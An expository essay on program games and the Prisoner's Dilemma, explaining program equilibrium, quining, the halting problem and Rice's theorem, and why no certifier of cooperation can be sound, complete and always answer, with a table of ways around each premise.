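# Can a program certify that other programs will cooperate? Undecidability and program equilibrium

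## Programs that read each other, and what computers cannot decide about programs

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs its own player's move. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly with the Prisoner's Dilemma as the underlying game. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two self-interested players end up with a result that is worse for both than mutual cooperation. Access to the other player's program changes this, because a player can submit a program that cooperates depending on what the other program will do.

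Computability theory sets limits on what one can work out about a program from its text. Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem show that no single procedure correctly answers questions about behaviour for all programs. These results seem to rule out a program that cooperates only with opponents it has certified as cooperative, but whether they do depends on the exact terms of the game and of the theorems.

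### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), gives a version of the dilemma that suits programmers. Each of two programmers must decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. If both open it, both do better than if neither does. The best result for either one is to keep the space closed while the other opens up, and the worst is to be the only one who opens. Opening the space is cooperation (C) and keeping it closed is defection (D). With numbers attached, and the row player's payoff first:

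| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row one more point either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same holds for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing their own move alone. Each player gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

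People have long looked for a reason to cooperate anyway. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces one such reason back to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a later version by J. V. Howard. It holds that because the two players are equally rational and face the same problem, Column will decide whatever Row decides. They will therefore each get 1 by defecting or 2 by cooperating, so cooperating is better. The argument is weak because nothing in the rules ties Column's move to Row's, a tie that exchanging programs supplies. Without it, a Row who feels sure that Column will cooperate still gains a point by defecting.

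### The program game and its equilibria

Player 1 submits a program *p* and player 2 submits a program *q*. A computer runs *p* with the text of *q* as input, and the output, C or D, is player 1's move. It runs *q* with the text of *p* as input to get player 2's move. The table above gives the payoffs. Tennenholtz credits John von Neumann with the underlying idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

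The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always outputs C and DefectBot always outputs D, so the program game contains the ordinary game as a special case. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) separates the game between the programs from the game between their designers. Only the designers make choices, and once they have submitted their programs, running them determines the outcome.

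A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game. Let *u*₁(*p*, *q*) and *u*₂(*p*, *q*) be the payoffs to players 1 and 2 when player 1 submits program *p* and player 2 submits program *q*. The pair (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium if *u*₁(*p*, *q*) ≥ *u*₁(*p*′, *q*) for every program *p*′ that player 1 could submit, and *u*₂(*p*, *q*) ≥ *u*₂(*p*, *q*′) for every program *q*′ that player 2 could submit. Tennenholtz coined the term in 2004, but the games are older. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) lists McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998) as predecessors.

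Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 1 against a program that always defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes this in a more general form. Two CooperateBots are not in equilibrium, because either designer could switch to DefectBot and collect 3, so programs can cooperate in equilibrium only if their cooperation is conditional.

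Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. For this payoff table, two programs that cooperate with each other form a program equilibrium if and only if both are unexploitable. To see why, suppose *p* and *q* cooperate with each other, so that each designer gets 2. If *q* is exploitable, some program *p*′ defects against *q* while *q* cooperates, and player 1 can get 3 by submitting *p*′ instead of *p*. If *q* is unexploitable, no such program exists, and player 1 can get at most 2 by switching. The same argument applies to *p* and player 2. Unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other exist. The oldest example, which later literature named CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

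### How a program gets hold of its own text

A program that cooperates with its copies needs its own text to compare with the opponent's. More generally, a program that checks whether the opponent "cooperates with me" must be able to write out its own text in place of "me". This looks circular, because a program that quotes its full text must also quote the quotation, and so on without end.

A program can produce its own text using an old trick called quining, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Consider this instruction: *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction, including the quotation marks. The quoted part is only half of the text, and the other half describes how to produce the whole from it. A program can construct its own text in the same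 way and, instead of printing it, compare it with other text or pass it to a subroutine.

Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem makes the trick fully general. Let *Q* be any program that takes two inputs, a text and a value *x*. Then there is a program *p* that does on input *x* exactly what *Q* does on the inputs (text of *p*, *x*). A programmer can therefore write "my own text" anywhere in a program, knowing that a real program exists that behaves as described.

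To prove this, for a program *A* with two inputs, let *A*[*t*] be the program that results from writing the text *t* into *A* as a fixed first input. A program can make this edit mechanically. Now choose *A* to be the program that, on inputs *t* and *x*, builds the text *t*[*t*] and runs *Q* on (*t*[*t*], *x*). Let *p* be *A*[*A*]. On input *x*, *p* runs *A* on (*A*, *x*), which builds the text *A*[*A*] and runs *Q* on (*A*[*A*], *x*). Since *A*[*A*] is *p*, *p* has run *Q* on its own text and *x*.

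Much of the literature skips this step and gives every program access to its own source code. Oesterheld does so, and notes that the same results can be obtained without this assumption by writing the programs as quines.

### Programs that never halt

A program in an ordinary programming language may run forever and never output a move. The payoff table has no entry for that, so anyone who defines a program game has to handle this case.

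Tennenholtz uses a small language without loops, so every program halts, and attaches a very bad payoff to submitting a program that fails to determine a move. Oesterheld allows either a guarantee that every program halts or a rule that running forever counts as some default move, say D. The second option defines a payoff for every pair of programs, but a referee who runs the programs and waits can never tell that the default applies.

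Duclaux and colleagues require the collection of programs that players may submit to be mutually halting, which means that every program in it halts when given the text of any program in it, including its own. The condition covers the whole collection because whether a program halts can depend on its opponent. For example, a program might run its opponent on its own text and copy the resulting move. Against DefectBot, it halts at once and defects. Against a copy of itself, it runs the copy, which runs the original, and neither ever outputs anything.

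From here on, running forever counts as defection unless the text specifies otherwise.

### The halting problem

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if a single procedure halts with the correct answer for every program. An undecidable question may still have a definite answer for each program, but no single procedure gives the correct answer for all of them.

The halting problem is the standard example. Given a program and an input, will the program eventually halt on that input? Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual modern proof. Suppose that some procedure *h* decides the question. Use *h* as a subroutine in a new program *q*, which takes a program *p* as its input and works as follows:

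1. Run *h* to find out whether *p* halts when its input is the text of *p*.
2. If the verdict is "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If the verdict is "does not halt", halt at once.

Suppose *q* runs on its own text. If it halts, then *h* returned "does not halt" for this run, which is wrong. If it does not halt, then *h* returned "halts", which is also wrong. The only assumption was that *h* always halts and is always right, so no such *h* exists.

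Most textbooks credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu find that this needs qualifying, because the paper does not mention halting and Turing's machines are meant to run forever. Turing proved closely related problems undecidable, such as whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book introduced the name "halting problem". The proof may also have circulated by word of mouth. In a letter to *The Computer Journal*, Strachey (1965) recalls that Turing explained a proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953, and that he soon forgot the details. Strachey then gives a proof of a few lines, in which a routine calls the supposed test on itself and does the opposite of what the test predicts.

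If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. Halting is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure eventually confirms every yes and never confirms a no, but may run forever when the answer is no. The question "Does this program run forever?" is not semi-decidable. Pérez-Acle (2026) explains why in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. If one procedure confirmed every halting program and another confirmed every non-halting one, alternating between them would eventually give an answer for every program. Halting would then be decidable, but it is not.

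### Rice's theorem

A player in a program game wants to know what move the opponent will make, rather than whether the opponent's program halts. Rice's theorem covers that question and nearly all others about a program's behaviour. Its exact statement uses two conditions.

A property of programs is behavioural if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, counting "runs forever" as a possible output. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem is that *in a general-purpose programming language, every non-trivial behavioural property is undecidable*.

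For any fixed program *q*, the property "cooperates with *q*" meets both conditions. It depends only on a program's output for one input, the text of *q*. CooperateBot has the property and DefectBot lacks it. So no procedure that always halts can correctly report, for every program, whether that program cooperates with *q*.

The proof turns a supposed decider for the property into a decider for halting. We can assume that the program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let *g* be a program that has the property. For any program *a* and input *i*, we can write a program *t* that, on any input *x*, first runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then runs *g* on *x*. If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* gives the same outputs as *g* and has the property. If *a* does not halt on *i*, then *t* never gets past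 its first step, so it behaves like the endless loop and lacks the property. Applying the decider to the text of *t*, without running *t*, would therefore reveal whether *a* halts on *i*. Since halting is undecidable, the decider cannot exist.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, *g* can be CooperateBot, and *t* becomes the program "run *a* on *i*, then cooperate". Even a short program of this kind can be hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and takes a certain action only if it finds one. If that action is cooperation, the program cooperates if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and that conjecture is still open.

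The usual proof that halting is undecidable builds a program to contradict the decider. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) uses programs that search for solutions to equations and contain no mention of the decider. The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, the problem of finding a method to tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For each equation, Brossard writes two programs that both search for a solution. If they find one, the first goes on to behave like a program with the property being decided, and the second like a program without it. If there is no solution, both search forever and behave identically. A decider would therefore return different verdicts on the two programs exactly when the equation has a solution. No procedure can settle that for all equations, so any proposed decider must fail on some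 program of this kind. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the argument. The argument still depends indirectly on self-reference, because the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem rests on that of the halting problem.

Rice's theorem also does not apply to properties of a program's text. Being identical, character for character, to a given text is a non-trivial property, but comparing the two files decides it. The property is not behavioural, since adding a comment or renaming a variable removes it without changing any output. *On the Semantics of Intensionality* (Kavvos, 2016) describes this contrast between behaviour and text as one between treating a program as a black box and treating it as a white box. Rice's theorem is about black-box properties, even though the procedure it rules out may read the program's text.

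The theorem also does not rule out success in particular cases. Immediately after the result, Rice (1953) adds in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Rice's version concerns the set of numbers that a program lists. The paper also considers looking only at programs that halt on every input, but this restriction does not help with questions about the whole set of outputs. A question about one input is easier. If a program is known to halt on the text of *q*, running it on that text reveals whether it cooperates with *q*, so the remaining problem is how to establish that it halts.

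### What a certifier would have to do

A certifier is a procedure that reads a program and may declare that it has a stated property, here cooperating with a given program. It is sound if it never certifies a program that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every program that has it. It always answers if it halts on every program with a verdict of "certified" or "not certified". A verdict of "not certified" does not mean that the program has been shown to defect.

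A property is decidable exactly when some certifier for it is sound, complete and always answers. For the property "cooperates with *q*", Rice's theorem excludes that combination. Giving up any one of the three is easy:

| Certifier for "cooperates with *q*" | Sound | Complete | Always answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify nothing | yes | no | yes |
| Certify everything | no | yes | yes |
| Run the program on *q*'s text and certify if it outputs C | yes | yes | no |
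| Certify if the text is on a fixed list of programs known to output C on *q*'s text | yes | no | yes |

The first two are worthless, so a further requirement is needed. Programmers encounter more useful incomplete certifiers every day. Many compilers include a type checker, which rejects a program containing a line that adds a number to a word, even if that line could never run.

An incomplete certifier can be enough for a player. Let *p* be the program that runs a certifier on its opponent's text, for the property "cooperates with *p*", and outputs C if the verdict is "certified" and D otherwise. If the certifier always answers, *p* always makes a move. If the certifier is sound, *p* is unexploitable, because *p* cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. If the certifier also certifies *p* itself, two copies of *p* cooperate, and by the argument about unexploitable programs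 they form a program equilibrium with a payoff of 2 for each player. This holds even if the certifier fails to recognise any number of other cooperative programs.

That gives the weaker grade of "useful", under which a certifier need only certify enough programs to sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium. But two people who have never met will not write the same text, so if each one's certifier recognises only its own designer's program, both programs defect and both designers get 1. Barasz and colleagues object to CliqueBot for this reason, calling its cooperation brittle. The stronger grade therefore requires a certifier to recognise cooperative programs that other people have written independently, perhaps in another style or language.

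A player who wants to be unexploitable needs a sound certifier. The player also has to move at some point, so a certifier that may run forever needs at least a deadline. Completeness is the obvious property to give up, but Rice's theorem doesn't establish how much of it must go. The certifier might have to miss only a few bizarre programs, or nearly every program that a stranger would actually submit. Do the halting problem and Rice's theorem leave room for a certifier that is both sound and useful, and if so, useful in which of the two senses?

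## The argument that no general certifier can exist, premise by premise

Rice's theorem rules out a general certifier of cooperation only if the certifier has five particular features. A certifier that lacks one of them may well exist.

Let *A* be a program that cooperates with the opponents that its certifier *K* certifies and defects against all others. The argument makes five assumptions about *K*:

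1. Behaviour: *K* judges whether a program cooperates with *A*, however its author has written it.
2. Universality: *K* accepts any program in a universal language.
3. Answers: *K* halts with a verdict on every program.
4. Soundness: *K* never certifies a program that fails to cooperate with *A*.
5. Completeness: *K* certifies every program that cooperates with *A*.

*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) takes its definition of a "universal" language from the logician Hartley Rogers. The language must be able to express every computable function. One of its programs must be able to run any other program given its text. Another must be able to write a fixed value into a program as its first input, an edit that Kleene's recursion theorem uses. Python, C and Java all qualify if we ignore memory limits. In such a language, *K* is itself a program, so other programs can contain a copy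 of it. Every program can also obtain its own text.

### The contradiction from halting

The proof of Rice's theorem used programs of the form "*M*, then cooperate", where *M* can be any program that needs no input. Since running forever counts as defection, such a program cooperates with *A* exactly when *M* halts.

If *M* halts, the program "*M*, then cooperate" cooperates, so by completeness *K* must certify it. If *M* runs forever, the program never cooperates, so by soundness *K* must not certify it. *K* always returns a verdict in finite time, and *M* can be any program because the language is universal. *K* could therefore be used to decide the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no *K* satisfies all five premises.

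The choice of default move makes no difference here. If running forever counted as cooperation, the program "run *M*, then defect" would cooperate exactly when *M* runs forever, so *K* would still decide whether *M* halts.

The argument does not depend on strategic interaction, since the program being judged ignores its opponent and *K* could be run by someone outside the game. The argument also proves only that *K* fails on some program of this form and does not identify one.

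### The contradiction from a contrarian program

It is also possible to write down a program on which a given *K* fails. Let *N* be a program that contains a copy of *K* and works as follows:

1. Run *K* on the text of *N*.
2. If the verdict is "certified", output D.
3. If the verdict is "not certified", output C.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists, even though its first step refers to its own text. If *K* certifies *N*, then *N* defects against *A* and the certificate is false. If *K* does not certify *N*, then *N* cooperates with *A* and *K* has missed a cooperator. *K* has to return one verdict or the other, so it is either unsound or incomplete.

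*N* is a contrarian program based on the self-testing routine in Strachey's letter. *N* outputs D where that routine loops and C where it stops, so *N* halts whatever the verdict is.

Kavvos proves Rice's theorem with the same technique. Given one program that has a property and one that lacks it, Kavvos builds a program that checks whether it has the property itself and then behaves like whichever of the two makes the check wrong. The new program must be able to run either of the two, choose between them based on the result of the check, and access its own text, but the construction doesn't require the undecidability of halting.

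A designer has to know *K* to write *N*. A variant that doesn't require this knowledge runs its opponent on the variant's own text and outputs the opposite of the opponent's move. It works equally well against *A*, because *A*'s move reveals *K*'s verdict. The same program therefore defeats every certifier that always returns an answer, although the program runs forever against a copy of itself.

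### What the contrarian match costs each player

Suppose *K* is sound and always answers. It cannot certify *N*, because *N* would then defect. *K* therefore returns "not certified", so *A* defects. *N* gets the same verdict and cooperates. *A*'s designer gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, and *N*'s designer gets 0, the lowest.

The result depends on which of its features *K* keeps:

| What *K* keeps | Verdict on *N* | *A*'s move | *N*'s move | Payoffs (*A*, *N*) |
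|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, always answers | not certified | D | C | 3, 0 |
| Complete, always answers | certified | C | D | 0, 3 |
| Sound and complete | none | runs forever (D) | runs forever (D) | 1, 1 |

In the middle row, *N* would cooperate if *K* returned "not certified", so a complete *K* has to certify it. *N* then defects while *A* cooperates. In the last row, either verdict would be wrong, so *K* never returns one. *A* and *N* both wait forever, which counts as mutual defection.

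So the contrarian *N* takes advantage of *A* only if *K* is unsound. If *K* is sound and always answers, the argument proves that *K* fails to certify a program that cooperates, and the player who relies on *K* gets the higher payoff. *N*'s designer would have done better with DefectBot, which gets 1 against *A* instead of 0. When *K* certifies *A*, two copies of *A* form an equilibrium, and *N* does not upset it because a designer who switches from *A* to *N* drops from 2 to 0.

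When *K* is sound and always answers, *N* outputs C against every opponent, so it behaves exactly like CooperateBot. *K* may well certify CooperateBot, but it cannot certify *N*. Any sound certifier that always answers and certifies CooperateBot must therefore give different verdicts on two programs that behave identically, which means its verdicts depend partly on how a program is written.

A designer could patch the certifier by adding the text of *N* to a list of approved programs. This would be safe because *N* still calls the old *K* and cooperates with everyone. But the enlarged certifier has its own contrarian, and so does every later version.

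Pérez-Acle built and ran programs of this kind, with "never performs a forbidden operation" in place of "cooperates". Each program looks for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Pérez-Acle wrote one against each of four sound certifiers, the simplest of which certifies any program whose text does not contain the forbidden operation. All four programs were safe, and none performed the operation in 100,000 steps, but no certifier certified the program written against it.

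Missing a cooperator can do more harm than this. If the missed program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, *A* defects, the other program defects in return, and each designer gets 1 instead of the 2 they could have had. So the number of ordinary cooperators a sound certifier misses matters more to a player than the contrarian does.

### If every program must halt

The halting argument fails in the many versions of the program game that admit only programs that halt. In these versions, the program "*M*, then cooperate" is admitted only if *M* halts, in which case it cooperates. More generally, anyone can find out whether an admitted program cooperates with *A* by running it on *A*'s text.

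Requiring every program to halt means giving up universality, because no one can pick out exactly the always-halting programs of a universal language. Turner (2006), in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming*, gives a short proof. Suppose that a mechanical procedure lists programs *h*(0), *h*(1), *h*(2) and so on, each of which turns whole numbers into whole numbers and always halts. Define a new program *f* that, on input *n*, runs *h*(*n*) on *n* and adds 1. Then *f* always halts, but it differs from each *h*(*n*) on input *n*, so it isn't on the list. If an organiser could recognise always-halting programs from their text, going through all texts in order would produce a complete list, which is impossible.

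The organiser of a program game can therefore either trust the designers or admit only a narrower class of programs that are easy to recognise. Tennenholtz does the latter by using a language without loops. For other languages, he suggests requiring each program to reach a move regardless of what the other players submit, but no organiser can check this for every program in a universal language.

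The contrarian argument still applies under the restriction. *N* runs *K*, which always returns an answer, and then outputs a move, so *N* halts on every input and satisfies the admission rule. If programs in the restricted language can contain *K*, then *K* still gives the wrong answer about *N*. Yet running the admitted programs gives the right answer about each of them, including *N*. These results are consistent because the procedure that runs the programs is not itself a program in the language.

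This can be stated exactly. Let *L* be a language in which every program halts on every input with the output C or D, and suppose that *L* meets two conditions:

- A program in *L* can run another program in *L* as a subroutine and output the opposite of its move.
- For every program *Q* in *L* that takes two inputs, there is a program *p* in *L* that does on each input *x* what *Q* does on the inputs (text of *p*, *x*).

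A predictor for *L* is a procedure that, given the text of any program *p* in *L* and any input *x*, outputs the move that *p* makes on *x*. *Under these conditions, no program in L is a predictor for L.*

Suppose that *P* is a predictor for *L* and belongs to *L*. Let *Q* be the program that, on inputs *t* and *x*, runs *P* on (*t*, *x*) and outputs the opposite move. By the first condition, *Q* belongs to *L*. By the second, *L* contains a program *p* that, on every input *x*, does what *Q* does on (text of *p*, *x*). So on every input, *p* makes the opposite of the move *P* predicts, which contradicts the assumption that *P* is a predictor. For certifiers, the relevant case is where *x* is the text of *A*, which shows that no program in *L* correctly predicts, for every program in *L*, whether it cooperates with *A*.

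Programmers have long known a closely related result, that a language whose programs all halt cannot contain its own interpreter. McBride (2003) proves it in *on termination*, a message to a mailing list for the programming language Haskell. Every program in such a language has a code number, and a function called *eval* runs the program with a given code on a given input. McBride defines a function *evil* that takes a code, runs the program with that code on the code itself, and adds 1. If *eval* belongs to the language, so does *evil*, which then has a code number *n*. Then *evil*(*n*) = 1 + *evil*(*n*), which no number satisfies, so *eval* cannot belong to the language.

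McBride's function uses its input twice, as the program to run and as the input to that program, and never quotes its own text. *Instruction sequence processing operators* (2009) relies on the same duplication in a more machine-like setting, proving that a language cannot contain an always-terminating interpreter for itself once programs can duplicate their input. In a program game, a program receives its own text as input whenever it plays against its own copy. Let *d* be the program that reads its opponent's text, predicts what that opponent would do against a copy of itself, and outputs the opposite. When *d* plays against *d*, it has to do the opposite of what it does. So banning quining would not make an internal predictor possible.

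The result depends on how programs represent other programs. In 2016 Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg surprised specialists by building a self-interpreter for a typed language in which every program halts. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, found that their definition allows a self-interpreter in practically any always-halting language that can encode numbers and pairs. Bauer called that construction an abuse of the definition and asked for a better definition. These self-interpreters avoid the contradiction because they do not represent programs as plain data, such as numbers or text. Players in a program game exchange plain text, so they cannot avoid the contradiction this way.

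The contrarian can arise even in a very limited language if its programs can refer to each other's moves. Tennenholtz's programs compare text, but van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, wanted players to be able to condition on behaviour. Whether two arbitrary programs behave alike is undecidable, so they replaced programs with small decision trees whose branches carry conditions such as "the other player cooperates". The trees are never run, and an outcome is coherent if every move in it agrees with the condition attached to that move. Suppose Row cooperates if and only if Column cooperates, and Column cooperates if and only if Row defects. Row's condition excludes the two outcomes in which the moves differ, and Column's excludes the two in which they match, so no outcome is coherent even though neither tree contains a loop.

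### Referees and players

A referee can predict every program in *L* by running it, but a player who writes in *L* cannot build the same predictor. The referee's only advantage is that no program in *L* can run its procedure, so no contrarian can learn the verdict on itself and then do the opposite. If the rules let players consult the referee before moving, a contrarian could ask about itself, and the referee would have to give a wrong answer or none.

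McBride notes that for any language *L* whose programs all halt, there is a strictly larger language, *L*′, that contains the evaluator for *L*. Programs in *L*′ also always halt, and one can still recognise them from their text. But *L*′ does not contain its own evaluator, so a referee for *L*′ needs a still larger language, and there is no largest one.

Suppose that one player may write in *L*′ while the others have to write in *L*. That player can submit a program that runs the opponent on its own text and copies the resulting move. The program always halts, cooperates with every *L*-program that cooperates with it, and defects against every *L*-program that defects. But if both players write in *L*′, neither program can run the other, so each has to treat its opponent as uncertified. Unless they have another test, both defect and each designer gets 1. Exact prediction of this kind works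 only when the predictor's language is richer than its opponent's.

In a universal language a referee has no such advantage, because the players could write any procedure it follows as a program. The halting argument applies to referees and players alike, but only where programs may run forever. Where every program halts, the contrarian argument still works, but only against certifiers that an opponent can run or consult.

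### Which premise each way out drops

No certifier can satisfy all five premises, but for any four of them, some certifier does. Pérez-Acle turns a similar observation into a test for systems that vet code before running it. The impossibility results apply in full only if the submitted code can express any computation with no fixed limit on running time, the rule is about the code's behaviour rather than its text, and every verdict must be backed by evidence that a machine can check. Systems in everyday use work because they don't meet all three conditions or because they do without a verdict on some programs. For example, the Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs rejects some safe programs, and Ethereum limits how much computation each transaction may use.

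For program games, the simplest change is to ask about text, as CliqueBot does. FairBot keeps the question about behaviour and searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that two FairBots "reason about each other's behavior, not each other's syntax". If the opponent does output C, a step-by-step record of its run can serve as a proof, so an unlimited search eventually succeeds. If the opponent does not, the search may go on forever. Barasz and colleagues also describe a finite FairBot that stops after checking all proofs up to a fixed length, so its search always ends but misses opponents whose cooperation has only longer proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies cooperation between programs with such limits.

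A time limit can also apply to the question itself, so that the certifier judges only whether a program cooperates within *T* steps. The certifier can decide this by running the program for *T* steps. This property is not strictly behavioural, because two programs with the same outputs may differ in speed.

The remaining premise is soundness. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what its opponent does against it, so it sometimes cooperates with a defector. Randomness alone does not escape the argument, however. Pérez-Acle shows that a randomised classifier that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program could be turned into one that is always right, by adding up the probabilities of each verdict over all coin flips and choosing the likelier one. A fallible certifier that always answers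 must therefore be right with probability less than 2/3 on some programs.

| Way out | Premise it drops | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Compare texts (CliqueBot) | Behaviour | An exact test for being a copy |
| Judge only the first *T* steps | Behaviour, since speed now counts | An exact test, by running the program for *T* steps |
| Restrict the language | Universality | Exact verdicts from a referee whom the players cannot consult |
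| Run the opponent, or search for a proof without limit (FairBot) | Answers | Confirmation of every cooperator, but possibly no verdict on the rest |
| Leave doubtful programs uncertified | Completeness | Certificates that are always true |
| Search only for proofs of at most *k* characters (FairBot(*k*)) | Completeness | True certificates, and a verdict on every opponent |
| Accept some errors | Soundness | Verdicts that are right about many programs |

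## Which claims about a program can be confirmed by finite evidence

So far, the certifier has checked only whether a program cooperates with a given opponent. Designers may also want to know whether a program halts against every opponent, whether it makes the same moves as another program, whether any opponent can exploit it, and whether two programs form an equilibrium. All of these questions are undecidable in a universal language, but some are harder than others.

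Claims about a program can be ranked by the evidence that would settle them. Pérez-Acle defines a certificate as a finite object that a fixed checking procedure accepts or rejects in finite time, and accepts only if the claim is true. A claim is semi-decidable exactly when every true case has a certificate. If every true case has one, a procedure can confirm it by trying all finite objects in turn until the checker accepts one. Conversely, if some procedure confirms every true case, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because a checker can run the procedure for that many steps and see whether it confirms the claim.

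### Claims about one match

The claim that *p* cooperates with *q* is semi-decidable, because running *p* on the text of *q* will confirm it if it is true. The claim has the form "there is a *t* such that *p* outputs C within *t* steps", and any such *t* is a certificate.

The opposite claim, that *p* never outputs C, has the form "for every *t*, *p* has not output C within *t* steps". If *p* runs forever, running it for any finite number of steps cannot confirm the claim, so some failures to cooperate have no certificate.

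A conditional cooperator needs to confirm only the easiest kind of claim, that its opponent will cooperate in their match. Harder claims, about how a program behaves against all possible opponents, matter mainly to the programs' designers.

### Claims about every opponent

The claim that *p* halts on every opponent means "for every text *x* there is a *t* such that *p* halts on *x* within *t* steps". It has two alternating quantifiers, "for every" and then "there is". Mayr (2025), in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, explains such formulas as games in which a challenger makes the "for every" choices and a defender makes the "there is" choices. Here the challenger names an opponent *x*, the defender replies with a step count *t*, and anyone can check the reply by running *p* on *x* for *t* steps. The claim is true if the defender has a correct reply to every challenge. Two quantifiers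 of the same kind in a row count as one, since a player can make both choices in one move.

Each reply is finite, but a full defence must answer infinitely many challenges. Sometimes a short argument answers them all. For example, a program without loops halts on every input. But no kind of certificate covers every program that always halts.

Translating non-halting into the claim is enough to prove this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the general rule that if a mechanical procedure can translate every question in one problem into a question in another with the same yes-or-no answer, then the first problem is semi-decidable whenever the second is. Non-halting is not semi-decidable, so neither is any problem it translates into.

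Pérez-Acle uses two such translations, which carry over to program games as follows. Let *M* be any program that needs no input.

- Program *a* runs *M* for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters. If *M* has halted by then, *a* loops forever. Otherwise it outputs D.
- Program *b* runs *M* until it halts and then outputs D.

If *M* never halts, *a* halts on every opponent. If *M* halts after *s* steps, *a* runs forever on every opponent whose text has at least *s* characters. So no procedure can confirm every program that halts on all opponents. Program *b* fails to halt exactly when *M* never halts, so no procedure can confirm every failure to halt either.

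These translations prove one part of Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1, which covers three rules for programs. Under the rule "never perform a forbidden operation", running a program eventually exposes any violation, but no procedure can confirm every compliant program. In a program game, "never cooperates with DefectBot" is such a claim. Under the rule "answer every input", no procedure can confirm every compliant program, and none can confirm every violator. The same is true of a confidentiality rule, under which a program must publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives.

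No procedure can confirm every true claim that two programs make the same moves against everyone, or every true claim that they don't. This holds even when one of them is CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Suppose a program runs *M* for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters, then defects if *M* has halted and cooperates otherwise. It matches CooperateBot exactly when *M* never halts. The program "run *M*, then cooperate" differs from CooperateBot exactly when *M* never halts. Confirming either claim would therefore confirm that *M* never halts, and no procedure can do that for every such *M*. Levine and Szentes (2006) prove in *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* that it is undecidable whether two programs compute the same function, and discuss what this means for repeated play and evolution. A player who wants to cooperate with everyone who behaves as it does faces this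 problem.

Counting alternations gives a ranking of problems called the arithmetical hierarchy. Mayr notes that the ranking is strict, meaning that each level contains problems that no lower level does. Pérez-Acle proves that the confidentiality rule and the rule to answer every input need both quantifiers. An oracle that could tell whether any given program halts on any given input would settle whether *p* cooperates with *q*, but it would not settle, for every program, whether that program halts on all opponents.

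The gap also appeared when Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs and judged each one after a limited number of steps. A test that stopped after 8 steps passed up to 30% of the programs that would later perform the forbidden operation, depending on program length. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none. For confidentiality, a longer test did not help. Tests of 64 to 4,096 steps, the longest used, wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. In the cases Pérez-Acle examined, the two runs being compared published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one was ahead of the other whenever the test stopped.

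### Recognising an equilibrium

Two programs that cooperate with each other form a program equilibrium exactly when both are unexploitable. Whether a procedure can confirm this follows from a small change to program *a*. For any program *M* without input, let *q* work as follows:

1. If the opponent's text is identical to *q*'s own, output C.
2. Otherwise, run *M* for as many steps as the opponent's text has characters.
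3. If *M* has halted by then, output C. If not, output D.

Every step ends, so *q* halts on every opponent. Two copies of *q* cooperate and each designer gets 2.

Suppose *M* never halts. Then *q* cooperates with its exact copy and defects against every other text, as CliqueBot does. If one designer submits anything else, *q* defects and that designer gets at most 1, so (*q*, *q*) is an equilibrium.

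Suppose *M* halts after *s* steps. A designer can pad DefectBot with a comment until its text is at least *s* characters long. Against it, *q* runs *M* to the end and cooperates. The padded DefectBot defects and its designer gets 3 instead of 2, so (*q*, *q*) is not an equilibrium.

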